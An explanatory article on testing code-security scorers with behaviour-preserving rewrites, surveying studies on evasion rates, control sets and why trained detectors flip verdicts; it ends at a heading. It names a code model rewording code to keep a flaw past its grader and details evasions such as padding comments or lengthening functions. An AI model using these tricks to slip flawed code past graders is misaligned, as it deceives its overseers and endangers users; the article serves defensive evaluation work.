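# Semantics-preserving code transformations as a stress test for AI safety scorers

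## What are security scorers, and what is a rewrite that preserves meaning?

A security scorer is a tool or model that labels or rates a piece of code as safe, vulnerable or malicious. Vulnerable code contains a mistake that an attacker could exploit, while malicious code is written to do harm. Scorers were first used to help programmers, who read each warning and decided whether it mattered. In 2026, many verdicts take effect without human review. They can block a change to a codebase, keep a package off a public registry, determine which AI model ranks higher for secure coding, or feed into a model's training.

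A semantics-preserving rewrite changes a program's text or structure without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or replacing a condition with an equivalent one. Such rewrites provide a simple test of a scorer. If the verdict changes after the rewrite, something other than the program's behaviour affected the verdict. This matters for AI safety because a code model whose output a scorer grades might learn, through training pressure or on purpose, to change the wording of its code and leave a flaw in place.

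### How scorers reach a verdict

Static analysis examines a program's text or file without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program and observes what it does. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares a static scanner to a human reviewer because both examine the code as written. A static tool can consider inputs that nobody has tried, but it has to approximate what the program would do with them, which causes both false alarms and missed flaws. Dynamic tools report what happened when the program ran, so Black and colleagues say they produce few false positives, if any. However, they miss any flaw that no test input triggers.

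Rule-based static analysers check code against rules that people write. The simplest ones search for functions that programmers should no longer use. More elaborate ones build a model of the program first. GitHub's CodeQL, for example, converts code into a database and queries it for vulnerability patterns. One common technique is taint tracking, which follows untrusted input (text from a web form, say) through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation such as a database command. Semgrep and Cppcheck are other well-known rule-based analysers.

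A second kind of scorer is a classifier that learns from labelled code. Risse and Böhme (2023) describe how six of these work in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. The model splits a function into short strings called tokens, converts them to numbers, passes the numbers through a transformer network (the design behind modern language models) and outputs an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the function contains a flaw. Nobody writes rules for the model or tells it which part of the function earned the label. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* that the model has to work out from the labels alone which program behaviour matters.

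Large language models can also give a verdict when simply asked for one. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests* uses this approach for languages that CodeQL does not cover, such as PHP and shell scripts. The distinction between these models and trained classifiers is not sharp. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on labelled vulnerabilities to write an analysis before answering yes or no.

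Malware scanners look for code intended to cause harm, and they usually combine several methods. OpenClaw, a project for AI agents, runs a marketplace of "skills", add-on packages of code and instructions. Its scanning partner VirusTotal first computes a fingerprint of each package and looks it up in a database of files it has already examined. If there is no earlier analysis, a language model reads the whole package and describes what the code does, for example whether it downloads and executes other code.

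Other scorers run the code. *Package Analysis*, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), records which files a package opens, which addresses it contacts and which commands it executes. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which tests programs for vulnerabilities. One model writes scripts that attack a program, and a verifier judges the record of what the program did.

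### How often the verdicts are wrong

Recall and the false-positive rate describe a scorer's ordinary errors. Recall is the share of vulnerable or malicious samples that the scorer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless samples that it flags. Neither means much alone, because a scorer that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false-positive rate. Many papers also report precision, the share of flagged samples that are vulnerable or malicious.

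Trad and colleagues gave several scorers the same 526 C and C++ functions, of which 266 were vulnerable. Semgrep flagged only one function, which was vulnerable, so its precision was 100% and its recall 0.4%. Cppcheck's recall was 6.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large language model, wrongly flagged 28.5% of the harmless functions. Its overall accuracy was 71.3%, which implies a recall of about 71%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rule-based tools, because the functions were cut out of larger programs and many analysers need code that compiles.

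*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives different figures from other data. It compared the two best-known analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, with a ground-truth set of vulnerable and secure code, and only 65% of Semgrep's reports and 61% of CodeQL's matched the labels. An analyser's verdict is therefore an imperfect measure of security even before anyone rewrites the code. For this reason, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, distinguish a program's security from the absence of analyser warnings, and ask that any check match the threat it is supposed to rule out.

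### Where a verdict has consequences

On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to a project as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. A project can automatically block the merge when a required tool raises an alert of a chosen severity, or while the tool is still running (GitHub, *Code scanning merge protection*). In July 2026, GitHub began showing security findings from language models on pull requests, but these are advisory and cannot yet block a merge (GitHub, *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests*, 2026).

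Package registries, from which programmers download ready-made components, have gone further by using scans to decide what gets published. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm, the registry for JavaScript, would scan every new package before anyone could install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, holds it for a human reviewer or blocks it. Some legitimate packages, especially security tools, can look like malware to a scanner, so npm now requires their maintainers to declare and explain what the package does. OpenClaw's marketplace acts directly on the language model's verdict. It automatically approves skills rated "benign", puts a warning label on those rated "suspicious" and blocks those rated "malicious". OpenClaw warns users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

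Researchers also use scorers to compare code models. In *The Language of Security* (2026), a snippet from a model counts as vulnerable if CodeQL detects at least one weakness in it. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it can miss many weaknesses. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SecurityEval, an earlier benchmark. In code generated by the assistant GitHub Copilot, CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 73.84%. Static analysis also doesn't check whether the code works, so a program that does nothing can get a clean result. de Moura and colleagues therefore graded 380,800 programs from 32 models by running them. A program failed their security test only if it behaved insecurely when given an attack input.

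Security scorers matter most for AI safety when they are used in training. A security scorer whose verdict trains or selects a code model is called a grader. In reinforcement learning, the code model writes many solutions, the grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of solution more likely. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) used program analysis for the security part of the score, alongside checks that the code worked. The paper acknowledges that its vulnerability detectors rely on heuristics and do not cover every type of weakness. Wu and colleagues replaced the analyser with their trained detector, which gives the code model two points for a solution it classifies as secure and none for one it flags. They did so because rule-based tools cover a fixed list of weaknesses, are slow when each training step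 produces thousands of solutions, and in many cases cannot process a lone function. Unlike a merge gate, which checks each proposed change as it comes, a grader scores the same model repeatedly, and the model changes in response to each round of scores.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Risse and Böhme surveyed the rewrites that researchers commonly use to test scorers, and most belong to a few families. Some rename variables, parameters or functions. Some change comments and layout, which have no effect when the program runs. Others insert statements that the program never reaches, or replace code with different code that computes the same result. Others restructure control flow, for instance by moving the body of a function into a helper, without changing the outcome for any input. Risse and Böhme also checked that their own rewrites still looked like ordinary software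 by measuring how predictable the code was to a statistical model before and after, and found it no less predictable.

A small example shows how little such a rewrite needs to change. MITRE's *CWE-129*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses that the non-profit organisation MITRE maintains, includes a C function that fetches one element from an array. In shortened form:

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
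    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

The function checks that the requested position lies below the length of the array, but not that it is at least zero. If someone asks for position −1, the function reads whatever sits in memory just before the array, which could be something sensitive. Here is the same function with new variable names and the condition reversed:

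```c
int get_value(int *items, int count, int pos) {
    if (pos >= count) {
        return -1;
    }
    return items[pos];
}
```

For every input, both versions read the array if the index is below the length and return −1 otherwise. MITRE's repair tests both ends of the range with the condition `index >= 0 && index < len`. With an array of four elements, the three versions behave as follows.

| Position requested | Original | Rewritten | Repaired |
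|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | returns the third element | returns the third element | returns the third element |
| 7 | returns −1 | returns −1 | returns −1 |
| −1 | reads memory before the array | reads memory before the array | returns −1 |

(Strictly speaking, the C language leaves the result of such a stray read undefined. What the first two versions share is that they attempt the same one.)

Now suppose that a programmer also makes the function return 0 instead of −1 when the position is too large. The behaviour has changed, so this is no longer a semantics-preserving rewrite, but a negative position still gets through. It is a vulnerability-preserving rewrite, which only has to keep the flaw present and reachable. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) studies rewrites of this kind, which must also keep the function's interface and read like routine maintenance. A programmer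 tidying up a function can make such an edit without knowing that the flaw is there.

Papers do not always distinguish the two conditions. Risse and Böhme define a change *t* as semantics-preserving if it leaves the label unchanged, so that *g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*) for every sample *c* in the dataset, where *g*(*c*) is 1 if the code truly contains a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. The version that returns 0 would meet this definition. So does one of their own rewrites, which reorders a function's parameters and would break any caller that was not updated to match. Broken calls make little difference to a scorer that examines one function at a time, but they would matter to a tool that follows data from one function to the next.

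Their framework yields two expectations. When a change doesn't affect the label, a scorer that was right before should give the same verdict afterwards. When a change adds or removes a vulnerability, so that *g*(*t*(*c*)) ≠ *g*(*c*), the verdict should change too. In the example, a good scorer flags the first two functions and passes the repaired one. Both expectations are necessary because the first is easy to meet alone. A scorer that flags every function that contains an array would give the original and the rewritten version the same verdict, but it would still flag the function after the repair.

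## How is a scorer tested with rewrites, and what can spoil the test?

Testing a program normally requires knowing the right output for each input. Software engineers call the source of that knowledge an oracle, and many programs have no practical one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance the same. If the program reports two different distances, it contains an error, but it may also report the same wrong distance both times.

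Chen and colleagues called this approach metamorphic testing. The tester checks a relation between several outputs because each output is hard to check alone. For a security scorer, the relation is that a semantics-preserving rewrite should leave the verdict unchanged. If a scorer flags a function but clears the rewritten version, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

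Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, tested antivirus software with rewritten programs. They took eight viruses that three commercial scanners all detected, and produced between 31 and 5,592 versions of each by randomly varying the settings of a rewriting tool. Every version was as malicious as the original, so the scanners should have flagged them all. A valid rewrite had to do everything the original did but could also do more. Formally, they required *p*(*I*) ⊆ *σ*(*p*)(*I*) for every input *I*, where *p* is the original program and *σ*(*p*) the rewritten one. They allowed the extra behaviour because they reasoned that successive versions of real malware often add behaviour to existing code.

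Rabin and Alipour (2020), in *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, later applied the same kind of test to two neural networks that guess the name of a Java function from its body. They applied seven kinds of rewrite to about 2.1 million programs, producing 4.1 million rewritten ones. In one case, renaming a single variable changed the guess from `compareTo` to `getCount`. When one of the networks was trained on the smallest of three datasets, 40% to 72% of its guesses changed, depending on the kind of rewrite.

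### Counting the verdicts that change

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers of this kind and found more than 60 labels for the metrics. Few of the papers reported confidence intervals. For security scorers, the most useful definitions come from *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026), which introduced a metric called complete resistance.

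Suppose a test contains *N* vulnerable functions, and the scorer flags *D* of them before any rewriting. The evasion rate of a rewrite is the share of those *D* functions that the scorer no longer flags. Functions the scorer initially missed don't count, because nobody would need to disguise them. If *E* of the *D* functions go unflagged after at least one rewrite in the test, the combined evasion rate is *E*/*D*, complete resistance is 1 − *E*/*D*, and the loss of recall is *E*/*N*.

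For example, suppose a scorer flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions. Of those 80, it misses 20 after rewrite A and 30 after rewrite B, and 10 functions are in both groups. The scorer therefore misses 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 functions after at least one of the rewrites.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before rewriting | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Evasion rate of A | 20 / 80 | 25% |
| Evasion rate of B | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
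| Evasion by A or B | 40 / 80 | 50% |
| Complete resistance | (80 − 40) / 80 | 50% |
| Recall after rewriting | (80 − 40) / 100 | 40% |

The last figure applies only if the adversary uses whichever rewrite works on each function. Applying B to every function would reduce recall only to 50%.

The loss of recall can be small just because the scorer caught few vulnerable functions to begin with. If a scorer flags 10 of 100 vulnerable functions and misses all 10 after they are rewritten, its recall falls by only 10 percentage points, but its evasion rate is 100%. Complete resistance, in turn, depends on the set of rewrites. Adding a third rewrite to the example could let more functions escape but could not make the scorer catch any that had already escaped, so complete resistance can only fall or stay the same. A scorer with 50% complete resistance under two rewrites is therefore not necessarily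 weaker than one with 60% under a different two.

### Why the test needs harmless and repaired code

A scorer that flags everything is useless, yet it has a complete resistance of 100%. Christodorescu and Jha's experiment could not have exposed such a scorer, because they tested only malware and so could not measure false positives. Sun and colleagues included 500 harmless functions. Before any rewriting, the five models they tested on these functions wrongly flagged between 11% and 70% of them.

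Sun and colleagues also found that every harmless function that a model passed before rewriting still passed afterwards. They took this as evidence that their rewrites weren't just changing verdicts at random. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because they chose the rewrites to push verdicts towards "harmless", which would leave these verdicts unchanged anyway.

Unrelated harmless code is also a fairly easy control, because it may differ from the vulnerable code in subject, length or style, and a scorer could use those differences to tell them apart. A patched version of the same function avoids most of these differences, since it may change only a single condition. Risse and Böhme built a dataset of such pairs. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) used both kinds of control, applying the same seven rewrites to one dataset of vulnerable functions and their patched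 versions and to another of vulnerable functions and ordinary code.

### When the rewrite changes the program

These measures are meaningful only if the rewrites preserve what the code does. Rabin and Alipour acknowledged that one of their seven rewrites, which wraps code in an error handler, changes how the program deals with errors. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) found in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* that such problems are common. They collected 28 publications that described 94 kinds of rewrite. Nineteen of the publications shared their code, and four of those (one by Risse and Böhme) offered several rewrites for C or C++, 39 in total. Hort and colleagues ran all 39 on functions from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 results of each by hand. Of the 39 rewrites, 23 changed what the code did.

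Some of the errors came from cases the original authors had not encountered. One renaming tool did not account for assembly instructions inside a C function. Another rewrite moved a variable's definition into a loop, so a later loop referred to a variable that no longer existed. Rewrites designed for whole files often could not be applied to a single function.

Of the 39 kinds of rewrite, 23 went wrong at least once. This doesn't mean that 59% of the rewritten programs in earlier studies were faulty, because a tool can fail on one of the 20 functions checked and handle the rest correctly, and some of these tools may have worked well on the data they were built for. A check of 20 functions can also miss rare errors, as Hort and colleagues point out, so the other 16 kinds may have faults too.

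Faulty rewrites can make a scorer look worse than it is. If a rewrite accidentally removes the vulnerability, the scorer is right to pass the new code, but the test records an evasion. The test may also record an evasion when the new code doesn't compile and so poses no threat. Other errors don't cause this problem, because the new code still has the vulnerability.

Even when the test used only the 16 rewrites that passed inspection, two trained detectors changed their verdict in 49% of cases. However, both were weak to begin with, at 65% and 62% accuracy on a dataset where always answering "not vulnerable" would score about 54%. In 25% of all cases the verdict changed from vulnerable to not vulnerable, and in 24% it changed the other way, so a tester who compared only the total number of alarms before and after would have seen almost no difference.

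### How to check that two programs are equivalent

Consider a faulty tool that turns the vulnerable array function from the previous section into its repaired version. Would the usual checks notice?

The easiest check is parsing, which confirms that the rewritten code follows the language's grammar. Sun and colleagues parsed their rewritten functions and accepted a rewrite if it added no syntax errors. The repaired array function would pass this check, as would most tidily written rewrites that change what the code does.

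Compiling is a stricter test than parsing. Sun and colleagues could compile only a subset of 1,434 functions, because functions cut out of larger projects lack the definitions they depend on. Four of their five rewrites compiled every time. The fifth, which renames identifiers, compiled in 90.9% of cases, although about 98% of its results had parsed. The failures were mostly caused by new names that clashed with names in the standard libraries. Sun and colleagues cautiously counted these failures as failed evasions. They do not assert that the compiled versions behave the same at run time, and code that compiles can behave differently from the original, as the repaired array function does.

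Running the program's own tests gives direct evidence about behaviour. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied each of 14 rewrites to three Python projects with about 43,000 tests between them, and every test gave the same result as before. They describe this as evidence that depends on what the tests cover, not as proof. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to security because programmers write them for expected inputs. The vulnerable and repaired versions of the array function give identical results unless a test uses a negative position. When a language model writes the rewriting tool, testing can at least remove bad tools before the experiment starts. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tried each candidate tool on programs with known inputs and outputs and discarded any that changed a program's behaviour.

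A better check for this purpose is to trigger the flaw itself. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) used Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. It put each rewritten function into the complete program, then ran the program with the original function and with the rewritten one. Vulnerable programs had to fail with the same category of run-time error both times, and harmless programs had to end normally with the same output. The confirmed success rate counts only evasions that passed this check and leaves out every program that the testers could not compile or run reliably.

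People can also read the code to check that a rewrite kept its meaning. For *NatGVD* (2025), two of the authors compared 100 rewritten files with the originals, after a compiler had accepted the whole set, and found them all equivalent. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a larger audit of 381 items sampled from 38,692 altered ones. Most kept their meaning, but the more aggressive methods sometimes changed it. That sample is large enough to estimate the overall error rate to within five percentage points, but it includes only about 11 items for each of the 34 methods, too few to show that any single method reliably preserves meaning.

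Reading works best on short, self-contained code. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used Juliet programs for its rewriting test because real-world flaws often involve several functions and a complicated build process, so an automatic rewrite could easily disturb the flaw. Two authors marked the lines that cause each flaw so that no rewrite would touch them. As a result, the test doesn't cover rewrites of those lines.

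Hort and colleagues would like rewriting tools to come with proofs of correctness, because a proof covers every input, including those that testers miss. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) requires a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, that the original program *C* and the rewritten program *C*′ give the same output for every input, or ∀*x*. *C*(*x*) = *C*′(*x*). Its main comparisons cover only 21 to 25 short tasks without recursion. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) proves that changes made by a compiler are correct, but only for code without loops or with some restricted kinds of loop.

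A proof of the wrong property may not reveal that a rewrite has removed a flaw. Compiler proofs usually show refinement, a one-way relation that lets the new program do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined. The array function's out-of-bounds read is undefined behaviour, so the repaired version is a valid refinement of the vulnerable one.

### Other reasons for a changed verdict

Even when the two programs are equivalent, the verdict can change by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To account for this in a study of coding agents, which are language models that find and fix bugs by themselves, Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the unchanged project and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, then compared the success rates. The average drop was at most 6.7 percentage points and was statistically significant in 6 of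 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. With one run per version, a tester could easily have mistaken chance for an effect of that size, or missed a real one.

A second possibility is that the model memorised the original code in training, since well-known bugs and their fixes are public. In that case, a drop after rewriting shows that the first score was too high, rather than that the new wording confused the model. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) examined this by checking whether the drop is related to how well the model predicts the text of the original code, a measure of its familiarity.

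Test data can also contain hints about the right answer. Juliet programs have comments and function names that reveal which code is flawed, so *Beyond True or False* removed them before rewriting the programs. Otherwise, a rewrite could have changed the verdict just by deleting a hint that real code doesn't contain.

### Random, natural and optimised rewrites

How a tester chooses rewrites determines what the result means. Random rewrites, chosen without looking at the scorer's response, measure average reliability, but only over the mixture of rewrites the tester sampled. Mahmud and colleagues deliberately chose this approach and describe their results as a lower bound on the harm, because someone who used feedback from the model could only do more damage.

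Natural rewrites resemble edits that a programmer might make. They show whether the scorer's verdict would stay the same after ordinary maintenance, and whether a change that defeats the scorer would also look normal to a human reviewer. Asgari and colleagues recommend that papers report how natural and readable their rewritten code is and how much of it compiles.

To make optimised rewrites, the tester uses a model's responses to search for changes that alter the verdict, so these rewrites are the right test for the worst case. They can evade detection far more often than random ones. When Sun and colleagues inserted text of equal length into comments, random text had an evasion rate of 13.2% and optimised text had a rate of 91.5%. They add that their optimised text often looks unnatural, so a style checker might catch some of it.

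An optimised test also depends on the tester's access to the scorer. With full access, the tester can use the model's internal numbers to guide the search. Without it, the tester can prepare rewrites on a different model and then try the same rewrites on the target. Full access usually works better, but Sun and colleagues found cases where rewrites prepared on another model evaded the target more often. Even a search with full access can therefore miss weaknesses, so an unsuccessful search shows only that this particular method found no evasion. Complete resistance is likewise a worst-case figure only for the rewrites in the test.

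## Why do trained vulnerability detectors change their verdict on equivalent code?

Trained detectors learn from labels alone, and training rewards a correct verdict whatever its basis. A detector can therefore match the labels without recognising flaws, by using any feature that happens to be more common in the vulnerable functions, such as their length or the names in them. If a rewrite changes that feature but leaves the flaw in place, the verdict can change.

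The early evidence comes from detectors that are now out of date. In *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) trained four detectors on C programs and tested them on other programs, before and after eight kinds of rewrite. One detector missed 9.9% of the vulnerable samples in the original programs. It missed 68.1% when the test also included the rewritten programs, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.0% to 19.9%. Experts spent about 105 hours checking 200 of the programs and confirmed that the rewritten versions had the same vulnerabilities.

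Those detectors used neural networks that predate the transformer. Newer detectors start from transformers already trained on millions of code snippets, so they might depend less on how a programmer writes a function.

### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Risse and Böhme tested six transformers trained to detect vulnerabilities: UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Earlier studies had reported that training a model on rewritten code restored most of the accuracy it had lost. But those studies used the same kind of rewrite, or a very similar one, in training and testing, so the models might have learned to ignore only that kind of change rather than irrelevant changes in general.

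To tell these apart, Risse and Böhme used 11 kinds of rewrite, one of which picks at random from the other ten. They first trained each model on the original functions and tested it on rewritten ones. Next, they trained it on functions rewritten in one way and tested it on functions rewritten in the same way. Finally, they tested this second version of the model on functions rewritten in each of the other ways. They ran all three tests on two datasets, Devign and VulDeePecker. For VulDeePecker, where vulnerable samples are a minority, they used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average change in score compared with a model trained and tested only on original code.

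| Training code | Test code | Change in accuracy, Devign | Change in F1, VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rewritten | −0.025 | −0.043 |
| Rewritten | Rewritten in the same way | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Rewritten | Rewritten in a different way | −0.032 | −0.059 |

Training on the same rewrite restored on average 69.0% of the lost score on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different rewrite made the average loss 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. The 77.5% figure overstates the harm because some models had lost very little to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.006 to 0.020. Two of the six models did slightly better on VulDeePecker than without the extra training, though all six did worse on Devign. The safer conclusion is that training on one rewrite did not help with others, and that any additional harm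 was small.

Training on a random mixture of the other rewrites recovered part of the lost performance. Risse and Böhme had expected this because several of their rewrites resemble each other, so a mixture usually includes one similar to the rewrite being tested.

In the first row of the table, average accuracy on Devign fell by only 2.5 percentage points, from 65.7%, but the loss ranged from almost nothing to 18.1 points depending on the model and the rewrite. These are also net figures, since verdicts that become correct offset verdicts that become wrong. Average recall on Devign hardly changed, while the false-positive rate rose by 0.035, so these rewrites caused false alarms at least as readily as missed flaws. The rewrites were not designed to evade detection, so the averages are a poor guide to the worst case.

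### Vulnerable functions and their patches

The second test used patched functions, on which a detector should change its verdict. Devign contains vulnerable functions from two open-source projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, but not the patched versions, so Risse and Böhme retrieved these from the projects' histories. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 26,200 functions, half of them vulnerable and half their patched versions.

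| Training data | Accuracy on standard Devign functions | Accuracy on VulnPatchPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Devign functions | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Models trained on the standard data could not tell a vulnerable function from its patched version. The best of the six scored 52.7% and the worst, CodeBERT, scored 29.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions raised the average to 59.8%, but those models did much worse on the standard functions than models trained on the standard data.

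A detector that gives the vulnerable and patched versions of a function the same verdict gets one right and one wrong, so if it did this for every pair it would score exactly 50%. It scores lower only if it gets both versions wrong, flagging the patched one and passing the vulnerable one, more often than it gets both right. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have got both versions wrong in at least 41% of the pairs.

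If a detector does fairly well on unrelated functions but fails on these closely matched pairs, much of its success must come from features that the patch leaves in place or changes in a way that makes the code look more vulnerable to the detector. This fits the results with rewrites, which can change those features while keeping the flaw.

A detector may also fail on pairs because it never sees the repair. Many of these models read only about the first 512 tokens of a function. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, examined 5,480 pairs from PrimeVul, another dataset of C and C++ functions, and found that in 27% of them the part that fits within this limit is identical in both versions. The model then receives the same input with opposite labels. This lowers scores, but because identical inputs get identical verdicts, it can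 only pull them towards 50% and cannot make a detector rate the patched version as more dangerous.

### Function length as a cue

Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, found that a function's length can affect a detector's verdict. They trained CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on PrimeVul and compared each model's scores for the vulnerable and repaired versions of 564 functions. All four gave the vulnerable version the higher score in fewer than half of the pairs. The more a repair lengthened the function, the more often the detectors got the order wrong. When the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher in only 25.8% of pairs.

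Length would matter because longer functions in the training data are more often vulnerable. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. A detector can therefore improve its score by rating long functions as more suspicious. However, repairs usually add code, such as a missing check, and the repaired version is longer in 81.1% of the training pairs.

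Bian and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into a part due to content and a part due to length. Write *s*(*c*, *L*) for the score of a function with content *c* and length *L*, and use + for the vulnerable version and − for the repaired one. Then

*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻) = [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻) − *s*(*c*⁻, *L*⁻)] + [*s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁺) − *s*(*c*⁺, *L*⁻)].

The first bracket compares the two contents at the same length, and the second compares the two lengths with the same content. Suppose the repair lowers the score by 0.05, but the added length raises it by 0.10. The first bracket is then 0.05 and the second is −0.10, so the repaired function scores 0.05 higher than the vulnerable one even though the detector responded to the repair.

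To test this explanation, Bian and colleagues selected 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and both versions fitted within the models' reading limit. The four detectors ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 12% to 28% of these pairs. The researchers then added unrelated comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer than the repaired one by as much as it had been shorter. The detectors now ranked it higher in 59% to 91% of pairs, although the comments did not change what the program did. When the researchers added the same comments to both versions, all four detectors still ranked the vulnerable version lower in most pairs, so the change came from the difference in length and not from the comments themselves.

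This is the most direct evidence that a cue unrelated to the program's behaviour can decide a verdict. It does not show that length is the only cue. Length affected UniXcoder much less than CodeBERT, and some detectors still had trouble telling the versions apart when both were equally long. Ordinary evaluation would not reveal the problem, because on PrimeVul, ranking functions by length alone separates vulnerable functions from harmless ones about as well as the trained CodeBERT does.

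### Sequence models and graph models

All the transformers above are sequence models, which read a function as a string of tokens. Graph models first convert the function into a graph whose nodes stand for pieces of code and whose links show, for example, which statement can run after another or where a value comes from. Because the graph records how the program works, one might expect these models to be less sensitive to wording.

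Ni, Shen and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection*. They trained three graph models and two sequence models on MegaVul, a dataset of about 391,000 C and C++ functions, and applied four simple kinds of rewrite to the test functions. The graph models lost 20.7% to 82.5% of their F1 score, while the sequence models' scores changed by less than 8% and sometimes rose. All five models were weak before any rewriting, with F1 between 0.12 and 0.20, so the largest loss was a fall from 0.141 to 0.025.

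The rewrites alone may not have caused these losses. One graph model lost between 38.3% and 40.0% under all four rewrites, and the other two lost similar amounts under most of them. One of the rewrites only deleted comments, which don't affect a program's control flow or data flow. If the losses depended on what each rewrite changed, they should have varied more. Something common to all four tests, perhaps the repeated conversion of code into graphs, may account for much of the drop. Ni and colleagues instead suggest that the sequence models are steadier because they are more elaborate and have far more parameters.

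The one clear exception was IVDetect, a graph model that packs as much information as possible from each line of code into a single node. It lost 61% to 64% of its score under three of the rewrites and 82.5% when the identifiers changed. A graph model's robustness therefore depends on what its nodes store as well as on the graph itself. Renaming can affect a model whose nodes contain names, just as it affects a sequence model, but not one whose nodes contain only structure. A change in control flow would still alter the graph of a structure-only model.

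Li, Qi and colleagues later evaluated 18 pre-trained models, all sequence models, and tested some of the stronger ones on 48,182 rewritten functions. They used four rewrites that restructure conditions and loops. UniXcoder's performance fell by an average of only 0.1% across the four rewrites. Averaged across models, one rewrite lowered performance by 1.3% and another by 15.8%.

UniXcoder's resistance to the rewrites Li, Qi and colleagues tested is surprising, because it lost more accuracy than any of the other five models in Risse and Böhme's earlier test on Devign. Li, Qi and colleagues suggest that its pre-training taught it to treat variants of the same code alike. That may be part of the reason, but the same pre-training did not help in Risse and Böhme's test. More likely, the two studies changed the code in different ways. Risse and Böhme mostly inserted, renamed or reordered code,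 and they found UniXcoder unusually sensitive to some inserted text, which none of the four later rewrites added. The studies also trained the model on different datasets.

The choice of dataset can reverse a ranking even within one study. In Risse and Böhme's results, GraphCodeBERT lost the least accuracy of the six models on Devign and the most on VulDeePecker. Anyone claiming that one design is more robust than another therefore has to specify the rewrites and the data. *SoK* (2025), which compared six large language models with a smaller transformer, also found little correlation between accuracy on ordinary code and robustness.

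The studies agree that renaming has a small average effect on most of the fine-tuned sequence models. It lowered the performance of Risse and Böhme's models by about one percentage point or less. When Li, Qi and colleagues replaced all names and strings with placeholders, the average of recall and the share of harmless functions passed fell by 1%. Individual verdicts still changed, with the models raising fewer false alarms but missing more vulnerabilities. Layout also affected performance when it differed from the training data. Removing line breaks lowered the performance of PDBERT, which was trained on code that kept them, by about 6.9%.

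Nearly all of this work uses C and C++. For Python, *Adversarial Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Python Source Code Vulnerability Detectors* (Farasat, Bouzid and Posegga) reports that the accuracy of two detectors fell from 97.8% to about 60% and from 98.8% to about 40% on rewritten code. These comparisons are weak because the rewritten test had only 42 samples, all vulnerable, while the original accuracy came from a different set that included harmless code. Recall is a fairer measure, and it fell from 80.8% to 59.6% and from 91.3% to 40.3%, but the size of the effect remains uncertain without the detectors' scores on the same 42 samples before rewriting.

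### Are the datasets to blame?

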